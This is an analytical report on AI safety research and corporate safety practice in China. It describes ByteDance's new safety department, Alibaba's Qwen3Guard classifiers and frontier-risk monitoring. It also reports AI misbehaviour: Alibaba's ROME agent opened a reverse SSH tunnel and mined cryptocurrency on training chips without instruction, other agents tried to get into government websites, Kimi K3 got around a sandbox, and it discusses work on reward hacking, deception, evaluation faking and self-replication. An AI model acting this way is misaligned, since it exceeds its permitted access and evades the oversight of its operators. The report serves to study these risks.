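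The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, reported that Seed is the first Chinese frontier laboratory with a separate safety and alignment department. Reuters and others repeated the claim with attribution, apparently without checking it. Seed can be first only among companies, because Shanghai AI Laboratory also trains large models and already had its Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI. Safety work close to the models wasn't new either, since Seed had the Responsible AI team and Alibaba's Qwen team builds its own safety classifiers. The department is new in that it has its own head, reports directly to the person in charge of the models, and has severe risks in its written remit.

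A drawback of that direct line is that Wu, who hears the warnings, is also responsible for how good Seed's models are and wants to launch them. A compliance department knows less about training but has less reason to want any particular model released. Seed says it will seek independent testing, which would help if the testers are allowed to publish what they find.

In August, ByteDance formed a second department with safety in its name, a top-level unit for AI data and safety on the same level as Seed. It is led by Wang Yinglei, who used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the unit grew out of a global data team, and its listed work is nearly all finding, generating, cleaning and judging the quality of data. But in late 2025, ByteDance advertised a job designing safety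 evaluations of models in its "Seed Global Data Team". If that is the same team, some of the people who test ByteDance's models for safety may now work outside the department that Yan runs.

IT Home reported the announcement alongside recent incidents at American companies. OpenAI disclosed on 30 September that it had notified more than 100 organisations about unexpected behaviour by its agents, and Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had tried to get into government websites without being instructed to. Anthropic's disclosure came four days before the news about Seed, and a large company rarely designs a department that quickly. If a single incident prompted the department's creation, the attack on Hugging Face in July is a more plausible candidate.

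No rival seems to have announced an equivalent department by the end of October. Moonshot changed its Kimi model that month, not its organisation.

### Alibaba's safety classifiers

Alibaba's main published safety product is Qwen3Guard, a family of models that classify whether conversations are harmful. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes openly licensed versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. One variant checks complete requests and answers. The other checks an answer as a model generates it, so an operator can stop a harmful answer before it is complete.

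Most such classifiers label content only as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A children's app would presumably use strict mode. To create the label, the team split its training data in half and trained two models on the first half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples to make one strict and the other lenient. Both models then classified the second half, and the cases on which they differed were labeled "controversial". The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The label marks cases where a small change in the training mix would have changed the classification. These probably overlap with the cases people disagree about, but the two sets are not identical.

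The headline scores somewhat overstate how well the classifier would perform in use, because the team counted whichever mode did better on each benchmark, and an operator has to pick one. On seven English benchmarks of user requests, the largest model has an average F1 of 90.0, against 87.0 for its best rival, PolyGuard. F1 combines the share of harmful text that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and 100 is perfect. The model would average 86.2 in strict mode throughout and 86.3 in loose mode, both a little below PolyGuard. The lead in judging models' answers doesn't depend on switching modes. The 4-billion-parameter version averages about 83.6 there in strict mode alone, against 79.9 for its best rival.

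The nine categories of harm include violence, self-harm, personal data, copyright and "politically sensitive topics", which the team defines as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. Chinese censorship also covers true statements, so Alibaba presumably uses other filters for its service in China. The classifier is clearly meant for foreign users too, since it supports 119 languages and dialects and only about 27% of its 1.19 million training examples are in Chinese.

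Qwen3Guard also covers reasoning models, in a limited way. The team trained it on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's own reasoning models, and tested it on reasoning that people had labelled. It catches cases where a model writes out instructions for making explosives in its reasoning and then refuses to give them in its answer. Like CAICT's tests of reasoning, it doesn't show whether the chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer.

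None of the nine categories covers an agent's actions.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from an Alibaba-affiliated team, confirms that the team had to deal with harmful actions while training an agent called ROME. The agent is based on a Qwen3 model and mainly writes code.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, it found that the odd traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the commands itself.

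In the most striking case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts inside a protected network and lets someone outside send commands back in. It gets around firewalls because they are mostly built to stop connections from outside. The agent also used graphics chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested or needed for any task.

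The team calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training by trial and error. "Side effects" is fair, but "instrumental" implies that mining helped the agent towards some goal. The team doesn't identify one, and mining coins doesn't raise a score on a coding task. The team also doesn't say who owned the wallet or the outside address, which would help to settle whether the agent was following hidden instructions to mine. The training tasks drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories, and one of them could have contained such instructions. The team ruled out the task prompts as the source, but that doesn't rule out a file the agent opened while working.

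The agent may not have broken out of its sandbox. The same report says ROCK, the system that runs the agents' sandboxes, can limit each sandbox's network access, but it does not specify whether those limits were too loose that day or the agent got past them. Loose limits would fit the pattern Colville found in other Chinese technical papers, in which agents used access that their sandboxes allowed. The incident is still important because the team learned of it from a firewall rather than from its own monitoring of the training.

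Afterwards the team sorted the incidents into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of the limits people had set, and behaviour that people couldn't trace or trust, such as tampering with logs. It built a system that plants traps in ordinary tasks. For instance, an agent editing code may be nudged to change a protected system file because that is quicker. The team then wrote examples of agents doing the same tasks safely and used them in later training. The account gives no figure for how often the violations happened beforehand, so any improvement is hard to judge.

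In the report, the team presents much of its work against reward hacking as quality control. Before a coding task enters the training set, one agent confirms that it is solvable, and a separate language model looks for ways to pass every test without doing the task. The recorded attempts then go through four filters. The first removes malformed commands, the second asks a language model whether the attempt addresses the problem, the third runs the code, and in the fourth, people inspect a sample. The team says it does this because an agent trained on faulty tests learns to exploit them. A search for safety papers would probably miss this work, even though it addresses a problem that Alibaba's Qwen team later called inevitable.

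### Ant Group, Tencent and DeepSeek

Ant Group and Tencent both run payment systems, and their published work tends to be about how agents can be tricked. Examples are Ant's OpenClaw framework with Tsinghua and the study of shopping agents by Tencent's WeChat AI and Peking University. Both companies have reason to value this work even if they are not concerned about loss of control, and they can get much of it from universities.

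DeepSeek has been harder to assess because it has published so little. The documentation for its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, didn't mention safety tests, according to *The problem with DeepSeek* in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. Transformer acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept them private, and thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. More recently, DeepSeek has published work on reward hacking, and its measures against reward hacking in agents were one of the main subjects of Concordia AI's 15 October briefing.

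Reward hacking is a natural first safety topic for a secretive company to publish on. Customers who pay for a coding agent quickly notice if it cheats, so reducing reward hacking is nearly the same work as improving the product, whereas testing whether a model helps with biological weapons doesn't improve anything customers see.

DeepSeek is also short of chips. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000, according to leaked remarks in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Safety tests of agents need computing power too, because testers have to run each long task many times. At a company this short of chips, a safety team has to justify every chip it uses, so a promise of computing power like ByteDance's would be very useful there.

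### Z.ai and Moonshot: cyber risks and release

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Moonshot, which both publish model weights, have become more careful about cyberattacks. Concordia AI reported in September that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. In a staged release, a developer typically gives a model to a limited group first, so that defenders can find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers get access to it.

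Z.ai had reason to try a delay of this kind, although it only helps until the weights are public. The risk consultancy RANE reported in *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding flaws in software, but it didn't identify the test behind the comparison.

Moonshot's case is similar, but there was less concern at first. When it launched Kimi K3 in July and planned to release the weights, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued that this was reasonable, since Moonshot itself admitted that K3 was behind the best models and it probably lacked dangerous cyber abilities. The next month K3 got around a sandbox in a British test. That makes the July judgement look weaker, though it doesn't prove that K3 could mount a serious attack on a hospital. By late October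 Moonshot had put limits on cyber offence in Kimi, according to Concordia AI.

How well such limits work depends on where they are. A check in Moonshot's own service applies to everyone who uses the service, and Moonshot can tighten it quickly. Refusals trained into the model remain when others download the weights, but those users can also remove them, and Peking University's work on alignment suggests that a little further training is often enough to do so.

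### What the companies publish

Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results alongside any model release in the past year, according to Concordia AI figures in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). This is a lenient measure, because a company that published one test for one model counts among the five. SemiAnalysis used a stricter measure, counting models instead of companies, and arrived at 3.6%.

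The two figures don't conflict, but both are misleading. Many of the models that SemiAnalysis counted are probably small or compressed versions of others, and few developers anywhere would repeat every test on each of those. The five-out-of-ten figure doesn't show how thin the reporting may be. Neither count gives the share of flagship models that came with tests for severe risks, which would be the most useful number.

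For the Future of Life Institute's broader index, seven reviewers, including Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the three Chinese companies and, for comparison, the highest-graded company, the lowest-graded and one from the middle.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
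|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta on current harms, which include results on standard safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarking. They fail on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. These results are roughly what one would expect from companies whose regulator asks about little besides content, and the reviewers also attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their regulatory environment.

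Some of the low marks result from companies not answering the institute's questionnaire. Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so the reviewers had only the two companies' public documents. Z.ai's overall score was 0.88 and Alibaba's was 0.87, a difference too small to matter. Poor practice is also found outside China. The index gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe, and the European company came last.

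The clearest gap is in frontier safety frameworks, which Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not have in June 2026. In a framework, a company states publicly which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. The best ones include conditions for halting development, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes. At least 12 companies had a framework by late 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

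Z.ai has broken a promise by not publishing a safety framework. As Zhipu, it signed the commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which required signatories to publish one. The open-weight framework it wrote with Concordia AI may be the closest substitute, but it is guidance for developers in general. Z.ai may not have published its own framework partly because Chinese companies see frameworks as the state's responsibility.

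*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found in January 2025 that Chinese companies had made pledges similar to those of Western ones. According to China Daily, 17 Chinese companies have now made voluntary commitments through the AI Industry Alliance. Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a company will keep to it either. The index criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their pledges to pause. Outsiders could see those changes because the original pledges were in writing, and would have much more trouble noticing a similar change at DeepSeek.

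### The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform

Concordia AI fills some of the gap by testing models itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers 47 Chinese and foreign models in five risk domains. The first report, in 2025, covered four: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI justifies the platform by arguing that one-off tests by outsiders don't show how risks change over time.

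Each model gets a Risk Index in each domain. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the GPT and Claude families, which are among the most capable, had low scores in every domain, so the index evidently rewards safeguards as well as penalizing capability. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses can therefore score lower than a less capable model that complies.

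This makes sense for a model that a company runs as its own service, but it understates the risk of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can remove the refusals. A Chinese developer could lower its index by training better refusals while a determined attacker could still use the same abilities. For open-weight models, the ability score alone would be a better guide to the worst case.

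Concordia AI reported that over its first year of data, the highest index any model had reached rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. One careless release can raise this maximum, and it stays there even if later models do better. In cyber offence, the indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then declined.

The 2026 results are worse. In May Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. If Concordia AI changed the tests in the new version, that could explain some of the rise, so the August figure can't be reliably compared with the 17–50% of the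 year before. The upward direction is more credible, because agents improved so much in those months.

The split in the May report is what commercial incentives would produce. Regulators, customers and journalists check whether a model refuses harmful requests, but almost nobody buys a model because it doesn't resist being switched off. However, the platform also covers American models, so the stagnation isn't evidence about Chinese companies in particular.

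### Why companies pay for safety work

Seed gives a commercial reason for its new department. According to UDN, its staff concluded that safety and alignment no longer serve only to prevent risks but also determine whether a model can be used on a large scale. After the mining incident, the ROME team similarly wrote that weak safety and controllability limit the adoption of agents.

Commercial incentives lead companies to fund safety research beyond content security, including work on permissions, hidden instructions, reward hacking and agents that exceed their orders. These incentives should grow as agents do more. They lead to very little research on biological weapons, because the victims of a pandemic would mostly not be the companies' customers. It is therefore harder to explain commercially why ByteDance included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in the new department's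 remit. It will be worth watching whether any of the first ten hires work on those risks.

Liability pushes developers to address the concerns of whoever is likely to sue. Within days of the launch of ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 in February, Disney and Paramount sent cease-and-desist letters over copied characters and scenes, and ByteDance said it was strengthening its safeguards. Research rarely gets such a fast response. Chinese customers also have legal recourse over data leaked by their agents, but usually only after a leak has happened.

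Besides preparing for the CAC's questions, a Chinese company with users in Europe or Southeast Asia needs filters in their languages and answers for their regulators. Qwen3Guard's adjustable strictness is useful for meeting these different requirements. ByteDance also faces political suspicion over TikTok, which an alignment team with staff in California may slightly reduce.

Open-weight release mostly has the opposite effect. A developer that gives its model away can't see who misuses it, can't cut them off, and can reasonably say that whoever runs the model is responsible for it. The developer also gains reach. Roughly 70% of derivative models on the sharing platform Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China's podcast *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. In it, the analyst Kendra Schaefer describes open weights as a geopolitical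 position for China as well as a business choice. A company that held back its best model on safety grounds would lose users and go against a policy that Xi Jinping has endorsed.

The state could change that calculation. In July, officials met AI companies to discuss restrictions on exporting advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE. Transformer predicted the same month that Chinese companies would soon stop publishing the weights of their best models. By the end of October, China had new export controls on AI, but Concordia AI thought they would not end open-weight releases.

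Schaefer thinks a major security incident could still change Beijing's mind and that, judging by its handling of COVID-19, the government would close off access rather than share what had happened. Outside researchers would then lose a great deal. Fudan's self-replication experiments needed models the team could download and run on its own machines, and a company that stopped publishing its weights would decide who could test its models.

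## What explains the choice of risks

Most Chinese safety papers come from universities, where professors usually have no agent to sell and so cannot justify safety work by pointing to customers, as companies can. The table gives five explanations for the risks that Chinese researchers choose to study.

| Explanation | What researchers would mostly study | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
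| State priorities | Topics in project guides and official frameworks | Work on a risk before officials take it up |
| Compliance | What regulators test, mainly the content of answers | Much work on risks that no regulator tests |
| Academic careers | Cheap, publishable work such as benchmarks and attacks | Slow, costly or unfashionable projects |
| Commerce | Failures that put customers off buying agents | Work on harms that fall on people who aren't customers |
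| International literature | The same risks as foreign researchers, usually a little later | Topics that start in China, or foreign topics that nobody in China takes up |

Some research, such as work on jailbreak defence, fits all five explanations, so it is no help in choosing between them. NSFC has funded work on attacks, companies need jailbreak defences to pass the CAC's review, students can publish on them quickly, customers want them, and foreign groups study them too. Deception and self-replication are better test cases because fewer of the explanations would account for research on them.

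### What visitors and interviewers heard

The fullest account by a visitor is the podcast episode by Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026. He didn't name the people he met or their employers, so listeners can't check who said what. He paid for his own travel and accepted about six meals. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, sponsored the episode. Organisers kept him out of some closed-door meetings because his main credential was a podcast.

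Labenz found almost no independent nonprofits working on AI safety in China. Chinese nonprofits mostly provide services for problems that everyone recognises, while in the United States a few people with an odd idea can get funding by convincing one rich patron. The people doing safety research in China are professors who advanced step by step through a doctorate, a postdoctoral post and a first professorship. He found them practical, more interested in reliability and the protection of minors than in unlikely disasters, and careful not to seem strange. He said he didn't know the details of Chinese academic careers, so his view that they discourage speculative work is mostly an inference from the people he met.

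A professor who had published a lot on AI safety told Labenz that colleagues didn't read *AI 2027*, a widely read American scenario about advanced AI, because it was "too political". Its treatment of rivalry between the US and China might scare people off. The professor was also surprised that Americans compare their "p(doom)", the chance they give that AI ends in catastrophe, over lunch. One conversation about a text in which China is the rival doesn't show that loss of control is off limits as a subject. Others told Labenz that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western ploy to slow the country down, but he met nobody who seemed to believe it.

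*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a short visit and unnamed contacts, and its contributors disagree somewhat. Alvin Graylin concluded that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Paul Triolo thought the field had matured a great deal in a year. He describes a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing models and institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for.

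Much of the disagreement between Graylin and Triolo arises because they were describing different groups. Graylin's judgement is mainly about commercial developers and regulators, while Triolo's is mainly about Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Compliance may well explain the companies' choice of risks but not the institutes'.

On their visits, Graylin and Labenz both heard claims that their hosts had an interest in making. Several of Graylin's contacts, who want access to American chips, argued that chip controls make AI less safe because laboratories short of computing power cut corners on testing. This may be true. At one large technology company, executives including the general counsel and the head of AI security insisted to Labenz that they cared about chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Graylin, however, found comparatively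 little attention to these risks.

Singer and colleagues used a stronger method, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, but they were studying CnAISDA, so they learned most about people who already dealt with foreigners. Their work also predates OpenClaw. They found that experts worried about catastrophic risks before the leadership took much interest, and that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. They also note that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals, though a professor with a broad grant still has some choice.

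### Did research come before official interest?

If researchers follow the state, papers on a risk should appear after officials raise it. The table gives dates for three frontier risks.

| Risk | Chinese research | Official document |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Fudan's first paper, December 2024 | TC260's framework 1.0, September 2024 |
| Deception | Tsinghua's *Nuclear Deployed*, March 2025, and Peking University's benchmark, May 2025 | CAICT's benchmark 2.0, February 2026 |
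| Behaving differently in tests | Fudan's *Evaluation Faking*, May 2025 | TC260's framework 3.0, September 2026 |

Research on deception appeared about 11 months before CAICT added deception to its tests, and research on test awareness appeared 16 months before TC260 described the problem. Earlier official mentions may exist, which would narrow these gaps. But the research probably came first, because in mid-2025 Concordia AI reported new Chinese papers on deception in the same newsletter as the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security, and those standards still dealt with current harms.

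TC260 warned about self-replication three months before the Fudan team's paper. TC260 and the Fudan team more likely took the idea from the same international discussion than one from the other. The paper starts from the risk lists of American companies, and Chinese and Western scientists had already named autonomous replication as a red line in Beijing that March. Still, the Fudan team could have read TC260's warning and run its experiment in those three months, since the experiment needed only one server.

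A year later, researchers and officials were still focused on very different risks. A Chinese standard on AI emergencies, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* summarised in late 2025, grades incidents by business losses, social harm and the importance of the services or data affected. Its example of the most serious grade is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and its example of the next grade is a mass leak of personal data. Around the same time, Shanghai AI Laboratory was measuring how often agents made unneeded copies of themselves.

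Ideas seem to travel from researchers to officials at least as often as the other way. According to ChinAI, people from CAICT, the AI Industry Alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security wrote CAICT's 2025 safety report, which cites a study of jailbreaks by a German research centre. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel through which policy ideas reach the Chinese leadership. If they are right, when a professor's topic also appears in an official document, the professor or a colleague may have helped to put it there.

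The state could still take a larger role from now on. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI in April 2025, which Concordia AI saw as a strong signal of more attention to both development and safety. According to Labenz, Xi Jinping spoke about technological loss of control at another session in January 2026. In July Xi told the World AI Conference that as AI advances, "the more rapidly safeguards against loss of control must improve". Labenz thinks Xi was referring partly, but not only, to control of society.

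Researchers have had only about three months to respond to that speech, which is too little time to design, run and write up a major project. The National AI Major Program's next project guide will be a better test. If it adds a task on loss of control, and the number of papers on that topic then grows faster than the number of safety papers overall, state priorities will have influenced research on frontier risks. So far, those priorities explain the funded work on hallucinations and much of the standards work, but not the early research on deceptive agents.

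### Did OpenClaw cause a jump?

Several teams published work on OpenClaw within about ten weeks of the first official warning. This may not be a surge, because many agent papers might have appeared in that period anyway.

In 2024 about 8% of the papers in Concordia AI's database had "agent" in their titles. At that share, the 50 or 60 papers a month in mid-2026 would include four or five agent papers, or around ten in ten weeks. The three best-known Chinese responses to OpenClaw (a framework, an auditing tool and a patch) fit easily within that number. The share had probably risen before OpenClaw, since agents were becoming more common everywhere, which would make the expected number higher.

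OpenClaw clearly changed which agent some researchers examined. It's much less clear that OpenClaw led more people to study agents, since R-Judge and Agent-SafetyBench had already appeared in 2024. Comparing Chinese and American agent papers from before and after the OpenClaw craze would help settle this.

### Compliance and commerce

Compliance explains much of what companies do. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT observed in its 2025 report that Chinese and foreign safety tests use similar methods but differ in focus. Foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests emphasise compliance with domestic law, policy and values.

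The same difference explains a dispute over the risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that "China cares about the same AI safety risks as us". Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* replied that conformity with the Party's definition of safety is a substantial part of the tests the CAC requires. Both are right, because Clark was describing what one state-backed laboratory chose to measure, while Lingua Sinica was describing the tests every company must pass before it can offer a chatbot to the public.

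Commerce explains companies' interest in agents better than compliance does, because content is still what the launch tests cover. Labenz heard that companies felt they had content more or less figured out and talked constantly about agents and whether people could keep them under control. Alibaba's ROME team was already training its agent to avoid harmful actions in 2025, months before TC260 named agents as a priority, and it gave adoption by users as a reason.

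Established companies should also be more careful than start-ups because they have more to lose commercially from an accident, and Labenz got the impression that they are. He thinks some start-ups reason that American companies released models of similar ability months earlier without disaster, so testing the same abilities again isn't urgent. This argument was stronger when models only answered questions. It also fails if the American company blocked a dangerous ability with safeguards, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded Chinese model. The evidence that established companies are more careful is mixed, since the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai, a start-up, almost exactly the same score as Alibaba.

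Neither commerce nor compliance easily explains why ByteDance's new safety department covers biological and nuclear risks, since no Chinese launch test seems to require such work. A Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), described the hiring alongside growing scrutiny of agents in both China and the United States. ByteDance may want to look responsible to foreign governments, which is a kind of commercial motive. Its staff may also read the same research as their American counterparts and worry about the same things.

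The missing safety frameworks fit the compliance explanation well if Labenz is right that companies leave standards to the government. He heard that they are in touch with regulators weekly and sometimes daily, and he thinks they might even consider it disrespectful to publish their own frameworks. A reader's comment on an AI Frontiers article offers some support. The reader claimed that DeepSeek and other companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out their commitments to the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. If so, they were reporting to a body close to the ministry while neglecting the promises that some of them had made in Seoul. Another possibility is that nobody penalises a company for breaking a voluntary promise. AI Frontiers found that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide.

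### What a career rewards

The most direct statement about careers by a Chinese researcher comes from Fu Jie, the interpretability researcher who told Sixth Tone that he couldn't find enough money for safety work. "People naturally need to know that doing this research won't hold their careers back," he said, adding that his own work might not be rewarded. He wanted chances of promotion as well as funding. This is one person's view from January 2024, when he was a visiting scholar in Hong Kong, where universities have their own funding and promotion systems.

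Working on safety probably harms a researcher's career less now than it did then. Output has roughly tripled since 2024, a Peking University paper on alignment won a best-paper award at a leading conference, and Tsinghua has opened a safety hub. A doctoral student can now point to professors who built a reputation on this work. But these changes don't show that promotion committees value safety research as highly as developing a better model.

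Career incentives explain the form of the research better than its subject. Tests and attacks need little equipment and produce a clear number for the abstract, so it's unsurprising that two Chinese groups released benchmarks with the same name within five months. But a student who wants a quick benchmark could write one about bias, banned content or deception, with much the same career benefit. These incentives are hardly unique to China.

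Some benchmarks also take far more work than researchers would need to do to advance their careers. PACEbench, by researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tests whether models can carry out realistic cyberattacks. According to AI Safety in China, its makers thought existing tests were too easy and artificial. They built networks of several machines, didn't tell the model which were vulnerable, required attacks that chained several flaws together, and added real defences. The seven frontier models they tested managed some simple tasks but did much worse on the complex networks, and none got past a defence such as a web application firewall. A list of multiple-choice questions about hacking would have been much easier to make and perhaps just as publishable.

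Career incentives are also likely to make replications, negative results and multi-year projects scarce. In both China and the United States, a junior professor who spends three years finding that a promising method doesn't work has little to show for it.

### Following the foreign literature

The frontier risks that Chinese researchers choose to study match the international literature more closely than they match any official document. Fudan's work draws on American risk lists, and the Tsinghua hub's slides include Western names. According to AI Frontiers, Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its 2025 risk tests with Inspect, software made by the UK AI Security Institute. One large company told Labenz that it has an agent that reports daily on the American discussion of AI safety.

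Similar research topics don't prove copying, because developers in both countries are building nearly the same technology and so will run into many of the same problems and try the same solutions.

At an event alongside the July conference, Labenz saw a speaker propose isolating a model's dangerous abilities in particular "experts", the specialised parts of a large model that switch on only for some inputs. An operator could then turn off or remove those experts. AE Studio and Anthropic published very similar work, called GRAM, that same month. The Chinese project must have started before GRAM appeared, so it can't be a copy, though both groups could have read a 2024 paper on a related method. Labenz couldn't find the Chinese work online, so outsiders can't compare the two properly.

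Reading foreign papers gives researchers possible topics but doesn't explain why they take up some and not others. Anyone who follows the American debate closely enough to study deceptive models will also have seen arguments for halting AI development, yet Chinese technical researchers have taken up deception far more readily than the question of a halt.

### The subjects that seem rare

Three subjects seem neglected: slowing down AI development, the state's own use of AI, and the risks of publishing model weights. This is only an impression, because Concordia AI's labels for papers don't include these subjects and so can't be used to count papers on them.

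Slowing AI development seems neglected partly because Concordia AI's database includes only technical papers, and arguments about pausing mostly appear elsewhere. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has called for the State Council, China's cabinet, to have legal power to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of dangerous AI under strict conditions. A World Internet Conference report led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge proposed international emergency procedures that include suspending risky experiments, according to AI Safety in China. The CAC organises that conference, so proposing to stop AI in an emergency evidently isn't taboo. The state itself held back companies' chatbots in 2023.

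These proposals apply only in an emergency. Arguments that Chinese companies should train less capable models now, without an emergency, are much harder to find, and they would contradict the leadership's priority on growth. Incentives explain this scarcity better than counting does. No ministry or company has an obvious reason to pay for such work, and a university might hesitate to endorse a funding application for it.

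The count is least informative about military use, because Concordia AI excludes autonomous weapons by rule and much of the relevant work would be secret in any country. The government does discuss the subject in general terms. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for keeping weapons under human control and for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications". Publishing tests of whether China's own systems meet that standard would be more sensitive. So would critical studies of AI in policing and censorship, which would examine the body that funds the university. Researchers probably avoid such work, but no interviewee described anyone being refused permission to try, and researchers who censor themselves leave no rejected applications to count.

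Chinese researchers study the technical risks of open weights. Peking University showed how quickly a little further training can undo a model's safety, and Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has warned that models with their safeguards removed could make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological material. But few studies conclude that a particular Chinese model should have stayed closed.

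Policy partly explains the choice of risks. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, and says such releases may bring international goodwill. Labenz adds that officials think they could contain a dangerous model at home by pressuring cloud companies and tracing secret operators through their electricity use. No other government could do the same, and he considers this a blind spot, particularly for biological risks that could spread back to China. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Beijing may still introduce rules that differ by level of risk.

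University researchers also depend on open weights for their experiments. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to technicians at Moonshot, the company's research team also favoured open release because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models. The people best qualified to argue for closing the weights would therefore resist the idea, even if the government had no view.

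Incentives don't explain every gap. Labenz repeatedly asked whether anyone was working on giving an AI a character rooted in Chinese philosophy, instead of a set of rules to obey, and found nobody. State funders would be unlikely to object to a Confucian AI. One professor said the reason was that his generation are all engineers and know less traditional philosophy than any generation before them. Chinese values appear in safety research mainly as a standard for grading answers, in tests such as FLAMES.

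### Is the West any different?

One objection is that Western researchers also study what funders will pay for. Labenz himself traces the American AI safety community to a few philanthropists who took a fringe idea seriously. Those donors cared about catastrophic risks, and the field they funded studies them. The large American laboratories sell models, and their best-known safety methods also make the models more useful to customers. Sixth Tone noted in 2024 that the Western debate, too, was mostly about present problems such as discrimination, privacy and jobs.

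The comparison holds well for companies. Labenz argues that OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average almost by themselves, and that without them most of the reported gap in safeguards between the two countries would disappear. He cites independent tests by Concordia AI and the research group FAR.AI, which both placed OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of other American developers, with Chinese developers further behind. If he is right, the neglect of safety at many Chinese companies needs no explanation specific to China, because most AI companies neglect safety when nobody makes them do more.

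Chinese and American universities also look alike. Labenz thinks Chinese academics took up AI safety faster than American ones, which is evidence against the view that state control suppresses the subject. He suggests they were following a signal from China's leaders, but the dates for deception and test awareness count against this. A simpler explanation is that the people most worried about AI could join a nonprofit in America, while in China a university was nearly the only place they could work.

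An American researcher whose university and employer dislike a project can take it to a foundation. This option is limited, because foundations have fashions and blind spots and a handful of them dominate the field, but it is enough to support people who argue for a halt to AI development or attack their own government's AI policy. In China, a researcher with the same idea would need a ministry, a company or a university to agree, and all of them have reasons to refuse. The difference between the two countries should therefore be small for research on jailbreaks or deceptive agents, and large for research that criticises its funders.

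Labenz guesses that philanthropy funds the Tsinghua hub, so the hub's output could test whether private money matters as much as he thinks. If it does, the hub's researchers should publish within a few years on subjects that other Chinese groups avoid. If they produce more benchmarks and jailbreak studies instead, a lack of donors does not explain why other groups avoid those subjects.
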